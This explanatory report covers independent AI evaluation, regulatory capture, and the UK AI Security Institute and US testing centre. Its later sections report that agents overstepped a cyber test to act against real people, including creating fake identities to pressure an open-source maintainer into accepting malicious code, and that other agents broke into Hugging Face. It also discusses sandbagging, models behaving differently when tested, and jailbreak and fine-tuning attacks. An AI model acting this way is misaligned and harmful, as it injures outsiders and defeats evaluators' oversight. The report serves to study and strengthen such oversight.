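# How regulators can judge AI systems for themselves: independent evaluation, adversarial testing and the risk of rule by experts

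## What a regulator must be able to check for itself

Public oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out whether AI systems are safe and lawful, and acting when they are not. A regulator with the legal power to act still needs to know what a system can do, how it fails, and how often. For the most capable general-purpose models, frontier developers, the companies that train the models, hold most of this information. They have the models, the results of their own tests, the records of how people use the models, and many of the people who understand these things. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because government has the duty to protect the public but companies have the technical knowledge.

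A regulator that cannot test AI systems itself has to rely on what it is given. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on what its models could do and on how outside groups had helped to assess them. According to Egan and colleagues, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief summary three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after. Anyone relying on those reports had nothing to read for the first three weeks the model was in public use. Faster reporting would still have left the developer in control of the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. An evaluator who sees only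 what the developer chooses to show is, in a phrase the paper quotes, "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

The regulator in that position lacks epistemic capacity, which is a public body's ability to find out and judge for itself what an AI system does and how risky it is.

### Evaluation, adversarial testing and monitoring

AI evaluation is the empirical assessment of a model or system to establish its capabilities, safety properties and risks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, gives a model troubleshooting problems from a virology laboratory and compares its answers with those of experts. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 per cent of the experts in 2023, and that the company's o3 outperformed 94 per cent in 2025. The score measures knowledge of laboratory problems, but not how much that knowledge would help someone trying to make a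 weapon.

An evaluation is independent when the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and reports them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) adds two practical conditions. The evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and its institution must last long enough to keep doing so. An agency that is free to publish its findings can still depend on someone else's computers to run its tests.

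Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. In one method, the tester takes a model whose inner workings are open to anyone, computes a string of text that breaks its safeguards, then tries the same string on a closed commercial model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) traces several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 to this method. Such strings can look like gibberish, and a person typing in questions would almost never find one.

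Both kinds of test describe a system at one moment. Continuous monitoring collects evidence after release, through incident reports, usage data and repeated tests. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. Kalkar and colleagues give two reasons why testing before release cannot replace monitoring. Developers update their models, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. The risk also depends on how a model is used, and the same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another.

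### What an evaluator can see

How much a test can establish depends on the evaluator's access to the system. With black-box access, the evaluator enters inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) rightly treats this as the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the system itself, while documents provide only the developer's description of it. But evaluators can try only a fraction of the vast number of possible inputs, so they can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Black-box testing also doesn't separate the model from the filters around it, so when a dangerous question is refused, the evaluator may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

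A willing developer can close some of that gap. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the options: a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch off the filters, and a view of the model's written reasoning. All of these still count as black-box access, because the evaluator does not see the model's internals.

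Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's internals, which might include the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs tens of thousands of attempts to measure that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can estimate it with far fewer. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list the methods it allows.

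White-box access gives an evaluator full access to a model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes while answering) and its gradients (how its output would shift if the weights changed). The evaluator can then compute attacks directly and fine-tune the model to see whether abilities that the developer suppressed come back. They often do, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training.

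Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the replies. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal state differs between the two conversations. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence than matching replies that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics, though the methods for reading internal states remain imperfect. Access to internals matters most where a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites a preliminary evaluation of o3 in which METR, an outside evaluator, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

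Even with full access to a model, evaluators cannot tell from the model alone where a fault came from. They also need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which means access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For instance, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Developers object that deep access makes theft easier. They have reason to worry, because even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. To reduce the risk, testers can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. They can also work in a secure room on site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues consider the remaining risk comparable to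 that from a company's own employees, but they concede that nobody has yet built an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once.

### Six requirements for a public evaluator

A public evaluator needs access, skilled staff, computing power, legal authority, lasting funding and freedom to publish.

Without skilled staff, an agency cannot tell a good test from a poor one. It also cannot simply buy tests from others. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that for many risks no evaluation existed, and that experts disagreed about how far to trust the ones that did. Recruitment is hard because companies pay more, as von Knebel observes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

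When evaluators get too little access to a system, including too little time with it, their reassuring reports mean little. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had a week or less before its release in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in a week testers can run existing tools and find the obvious weaknesses, but seldom have time to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

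An agency without computing power can write tests, but somebody else has to run them. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. One of them, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of computing power. Where African teams designed the tests but did not control the resources, they were at most partly independent. In the only two projects with a high level of independence, they controlled both the design and the resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which weakens the comparison. Hardware is not always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the hospitals that supplied the scans could not have run the evaluation themselves because they lacked the expertise and had too little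 say over the design.

A regulator needs legal authority to evaluate a system so that the developer cannot refuse. At present, outside evaluators mostly work where a company opts in or pays for the evaluation, so companies can decline. That authority has to cover whoever holds the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside software firm to extract the data and failed to produce complete and credible records in time, which hampered the audits that followed.

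An agency that tested this year's model needs continued funding to test next year's. All twelve of the African projects relied on grants, credits or partnerships with an end date, and a project loses its ability to test when that support ends. Von Knebel notes that underfunded regulators also rely more heavily on the companies they oversee for information, support and even staff.

An agency that is not allowed to publish its findings may know of a danger that the public does not. The restriction can also change what evaluators look for, because those who rely on a company's goodwill have reason to avoid findings that could end their access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence.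 Freedom to publish need not extend to every detail, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits.

### How companies capture a regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it regulates. Economists first attributed it to money and jobs. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, or its officials may hope to work for them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which seems to have attracted fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. The evidence on the influence of job prospects is mixed. Von Knebel cites research in which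 commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office, and other studies in which firms preferred to hire tougher regulators.

An industry can capture its regulators through culture and status, without offering them any reward. Officials tend to accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Kwak argues that before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the financial sector seems to have convinced its regulators that deregulation served the public. AI evaluators face the same influence, since many share professional circles and schools of thought with developers' staff.

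Information capture arises because a regulator depends on the companies it regulates for its facts. A company can overwhelm an agency with technical detail, or share only the evidence that suits it, and officials acting in good faith will still reach the company's conclusion. Kwak recalls that the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would not reduce this dependence, but a regulator that could run its own calculation or test could contest the company's figure.

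For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, nine named the management of information and seven named cultural capture through status. These are informed impressions, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers allege capture far more often than they prove it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) attempted a direct test, with largely negative results. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were flooding regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. After adjusting for length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments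 and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. Developers could still influence regulators by withholding test results, which is more worrying and would not be detected in this study because withheld results don't appear in public comments.

### When experts make the political choice

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Bertsou and colleagues' definition of technocracy as decision-making led by experts. Technocratic capture occurs when political choices pass to experts whom the public did not authorise and cannot easily check, whether or not a company is involved.

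Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to the US Congress. Under it, government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk: an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. If industry pressure led an agency to adopt that threshold against the public interest, that would be regulatory capture. But the agency's own scientists could also choose the same threshold without any industry influence, because they found it sensible. A person whom a faulty system wrongly denied a job or a benefit would still fall outside the agency's concern, even though neither voters nor their representatives had chosen to leave that person out.

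Choices of this kind are easy to miss in technical work. Reuel and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness in an AI system, so whoever picks the measure also chooses between rival ideas of fair treatment. For Adan and colleagues, deciding what counts as harm is likewise a problem of governance as well as method. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks call for intervention and evaluators apply the criteria. That division is easier to write into a statute than to maintain in practice, because lawmakers often learn that a risk exists from the evaluators who chose to look for it. People disagree about how much of this delegation a democracy should accept.

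The remedies for the two kinds of capture conflict. An agency that hires specialists, runs its own computers and wins the right to look inside models has less need to take a company's word, but it also concentrates knowledge in a small group of officials whom ministers, legislators and citizens are poorly placed to contradict. Von Knebel objects on democratic grounds to letting private companies alone decide what regulators know. Moving that knowledge into a public agency answers part of the objection, since an elected government can redirect an agency or replace its head. But the government would still need a way to tell when the agency's experts are wrong or have decided a question that was not theirs to decide.

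## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testing by voluntary agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government, in many cases before companies release them. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A government witness told Parliament that the taskforce and the November 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park took up much of the government's effort on AI. AISI is a directorate of a government department and has no statute of its own. It cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model.

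### Staff, money and tools

AISI recruited quickly, taking on 23 researchers, along with leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, between October 2023 and February 2024. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Hiring from the laboratories brought in skills that the civil service lacked, but also a risk of the cultural capture that Kwak describes.

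Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Some of AISI's money goes to outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems act as intended. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

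AISI gives away much of its software. In April 2024 it published Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of language models, and that November it added dozens of ready-made tests. Later tools help evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test, or decide when a test has run long enough to give a stable result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. Open tools let outsiders check AISI's methods, which is one way to find out when a government's experts are wrong. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, because they don't have access to it.

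### One line of models, from access to report

AISI's 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos models show how the process works. The developer first agrees to provide the model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, developers also let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

AISI then sets the model two kinds of cyber task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a piece of data hidden in a vulnerable system. In a cyber range, it must work its way through a simulated network over many steps. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises AISI's results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model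 to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the range in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Evaluators also read the records of what the model did, because a score alone can mislead. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 such records and found refusals and faulty use of tools, either of which can make a model look less able than it is. Cheating can make a model look more able than it is, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

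AISI shares its findings with the developer, security agencies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and publishes many of them. The developer then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the model or release it as it is. No British official can hold the model back because of AISI's findings. The National Cyber Security Centre can advise British organisations on how to prepare their cyber defences.

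That arrangement came up in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026. AISI had tested two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before Anthropic released them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the debate. One peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models, that the government had advised companies and regulators on precautions, and that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks. She neither confirmed nor denied the peer's claim, so the only support for it is the peer's own statement.

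The claim is plausible because four months earlier AISI had published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. Since even those systems can be jailbroken, a known jailbreak does not by itself show that a launch was reckless. That depends largely on how much skill and time the jailbreak took and what Anthropic fixed before release, and the debate covered neither. By then, the US government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models.

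### What the testing has found and changed

By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) stated that the findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the department's annual report, write that pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. But Narayan did not name any of the models or changes, so the public cannot tell how often companies acted on a finding rather than releasing the model anyway.

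AISI has published firmer evidence about the pace of progress. It found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every five months since late 2024, a figure that Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, reported to the Commons in September. AISI also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind leading companies' closed models. The gap on cyber tasks was six to ten months for most of 2025 but had narrowed to four to seven months by mid-2026. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long a dangerous ability will stay behind a company's safeguards before it becomes available to everyone.

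AISI has no formal powers, but its findings have influenced the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to him that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". It was highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said he would seek an agreement on AI when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he named independent verification among his principles.

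### How the computing budget changes the result

A model's score depends partly on how much computing the evaluator lets it use. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most tests stop an AI agent once it has used a fixed number of them. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI briefing of July 2026, reports the effect of raising that limit. Performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 per cent when the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. Around 8 per cent of AISI's own short cyber tasks took at least ten million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

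A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In the cyber and software tasks that AISI studied, when the time a skilled person would take doubles, the tokens an agent needs grow by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model has an 80 per cent chance of success. For the leading models, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

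The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI's estimate of a doubling roughly every five months came from tests with the lower limit. With the higher limit, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models make better use of extra computing.

A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. An agency that can afford only short runs will therefore tend to underestimate the newest models most, making its reports too reassuring. But on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Tests at the largest budgets may overstate today's risk, since few attackers would pay for that much computing, but the cost of each token is falling, so abilities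 that are expensive to use now may soon be cheap. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative answer.

### When a model recognises the test

More computing power does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026 AISI reported on whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously. AISI called this its most encouraging finding, but said it could not rule out that the models were behaving differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

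In a separate exercise that month, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a concern because an agent that can work out whose computer it is running on may well be able to work out that it is being tested.

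### The cyber test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. An AI agent in a routine cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

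AISI had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access so that it could see the most they could do, but this also made the test hazardous. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

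The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and the alert came from its general security systems. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding. A public evaluator therefore also has to pay for secure facilities and live monitoring, or its tests may cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

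AISI investigated itself first. Its staff used software and manual checks to search the records of all 122 runs, told the platform that hosted the project, contacted others affected by the agents and published a technical report. They also began auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour they might have missed. AISI promised tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent while it works. It also said it intended to have METR, the outside evaluator, carry out an independent review.

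In October AISI's researchers published a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. A model that believes it is being tested, rightly or not, may therefore behave better than it would in real use, or may treat the supposed test as an excuse to behave worse.

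According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That suspicion is weak in AISI's case, because it had no product to sell and its report embarrassed it. But AISI, which made the mistakes, also chose which records to read closely and how to explain them. Anthropic did its own analysis, but it had made the model. A review by METR would come closer to independent evaluation if METR could set its own questions.

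### Who gets the model first

AISI's access was uncertain from early on. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried in 2024 by reports that developers had not given it some models before release, despite promising to do so at Bletchley Park. In September 2026 a foreign government became involved.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released the model without AISI's tests, the first time it had done so. Anthropic restricted the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until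 US agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the request on the grounds that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that neither the administration nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests at least a month before the reversal.

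Despite its skills, tools and record of useful findings, AISI turned out to need the consent of the developer's home government as well as the developer's own. A British law could oblige a company to cooperate, but the US government could still refuse to allow it.

### Answering to Parliament

AISI reports to ministers. Select committees, the groups of MPs who examine the work of government, question both the institute and ministers. In September 2026, two committee chairs wrote critical letters within four days of each other.

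In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah of the science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her immediate concern was an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She also called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA does not test models for the government, but this kind of tie between public bodies and industry is a concern in theories of regulatory capture.

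The second letter went to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI was dealing with its own security incident for part of that time, but the committee needed its evidence to complete an inquiry. AISI appeared on 13 October in the last panel of a session, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

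MPs can therefore get answers from AISI, though in this case it took about three months. They depend more on ministers to see its advice. AISI addressed its November warning to the prime minister, and MPs learned of it because Burnham chose to read from it and publish it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. MPs can ask AISI how it reached a conclusion and call other experts to dispute it, but they have no laboratory where they can check the answer.

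### Whether AISI should have legal powers

In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of a legal power to obtain models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment.

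Ministers have been less consistent. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government promise to put AISI on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. By 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government announced changes to legislation and incident response in October.

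There are several arguments for holding back. A government witness told UK Parliament that ministers had wanted to build public expertise first, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit such a fast-changing technology. Ministers also say that sector regulators best understand the risks in their own fields. In the June debate the minister said AISI gets early access because developers respect it. A company that now hands over a model with its filters off might give a regulator only what the law required. This concern is serious, but the events of September weaken it, because goodwill failed even though AISI had no powers for anyone to fear.

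The limited reach of British law is a harder problem. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then keep the model out of the country, and AISI would still not have tested it.

Critics of delay answer that waiting also does harm. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said that "wait and see" had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", and gave the example of young people whom AI had screened out of jobs without their knowledge (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That harm is real, but giving AISI a right to test frontier models would do little about it, because protecting job applicants would require rules for employers.

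Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI rely less on early access, whatever Parliament decides. They want it to help set the requirements for private testing firms and to lead research on questions such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This work would continue through another dispute with Washington, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

Parliament could also give AISI a right to test models but no power to stop their release. A right to test would have strengthened AISI's position when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. It would not have met the complaint of the peer who said that Anthropic had released a model despite AISI's findings, because that would require a power to stop releases. If AISI held both powers, the scientists who measured a danger would also decide how much of it the public should accept. The committee would leave that decision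 to ministers who answer to Parliament, and the first of the ten gaps it lists is that nobody has yet defined which harms and risks are acceptable.

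## The US testing centre: classified tests and White House control

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, using a power that the British government lacks. The department also houses the federal government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but CAISSI has no regulatory powers. Under an executive order that President Trump signed the same month, an intelligence agency uses classified tests to decide which models the government should see early.

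### From safety institute to CAISSI

The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the test results and did not include every frontier developer.

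In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its new tasks included helping to write voluntary standards, identifying AI abilities that might threaten national security (in cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons) and assessing foreign AI systems.

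In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models, but it does need permission to test the closed models of American companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. That role helps it to obtain models, but also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

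CAISI took its latest name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the president's preferred term.

The centre's budget has not kept up with advances in AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI receives. That has to cover both researchers and the computing power for long tests. The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so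 it does not seem to regard the centre as a threat.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities AISI had measured. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the danger as models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help.

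The order first directs the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security to build a classified benchmarking process. This is a secret set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber abilities. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through its cyber security agency. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

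The departments must then set the threshold of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The order says that "such a determination" belongs to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both, but in each case a military intelligence agency has the final word. WSGR Data Advisor says the process will probably run as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian regulator would normally carry out.

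Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that receive a model early to strengthen their defences. The government helps the developer choose them, but the order sets no criteria.

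The order allows at most 30 days, which would be far longer than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

All of this is formally voluntary. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it. The Congressional Research Service notes that under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money.

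Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) is more favourable in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. She thinks the order lays the basis for a workable system, and that its failing is to leave that system voluntary. But a mandatory version would still cover only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, or because it wrongly rejected job applicants. The order also does not require test results to be published or reported to Congress, so legislators might not learn what the tests had left out.

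### Who checks the NSA's judgement

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, or the threshold is set at the wrong level, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. The director must consult other officials, but they cannot overrule the decision.

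The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, and the candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they take no money from AI developers. The assessors would check a system first and federal agencies would still make the final decision, as in the government's programme for approving cloud services. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

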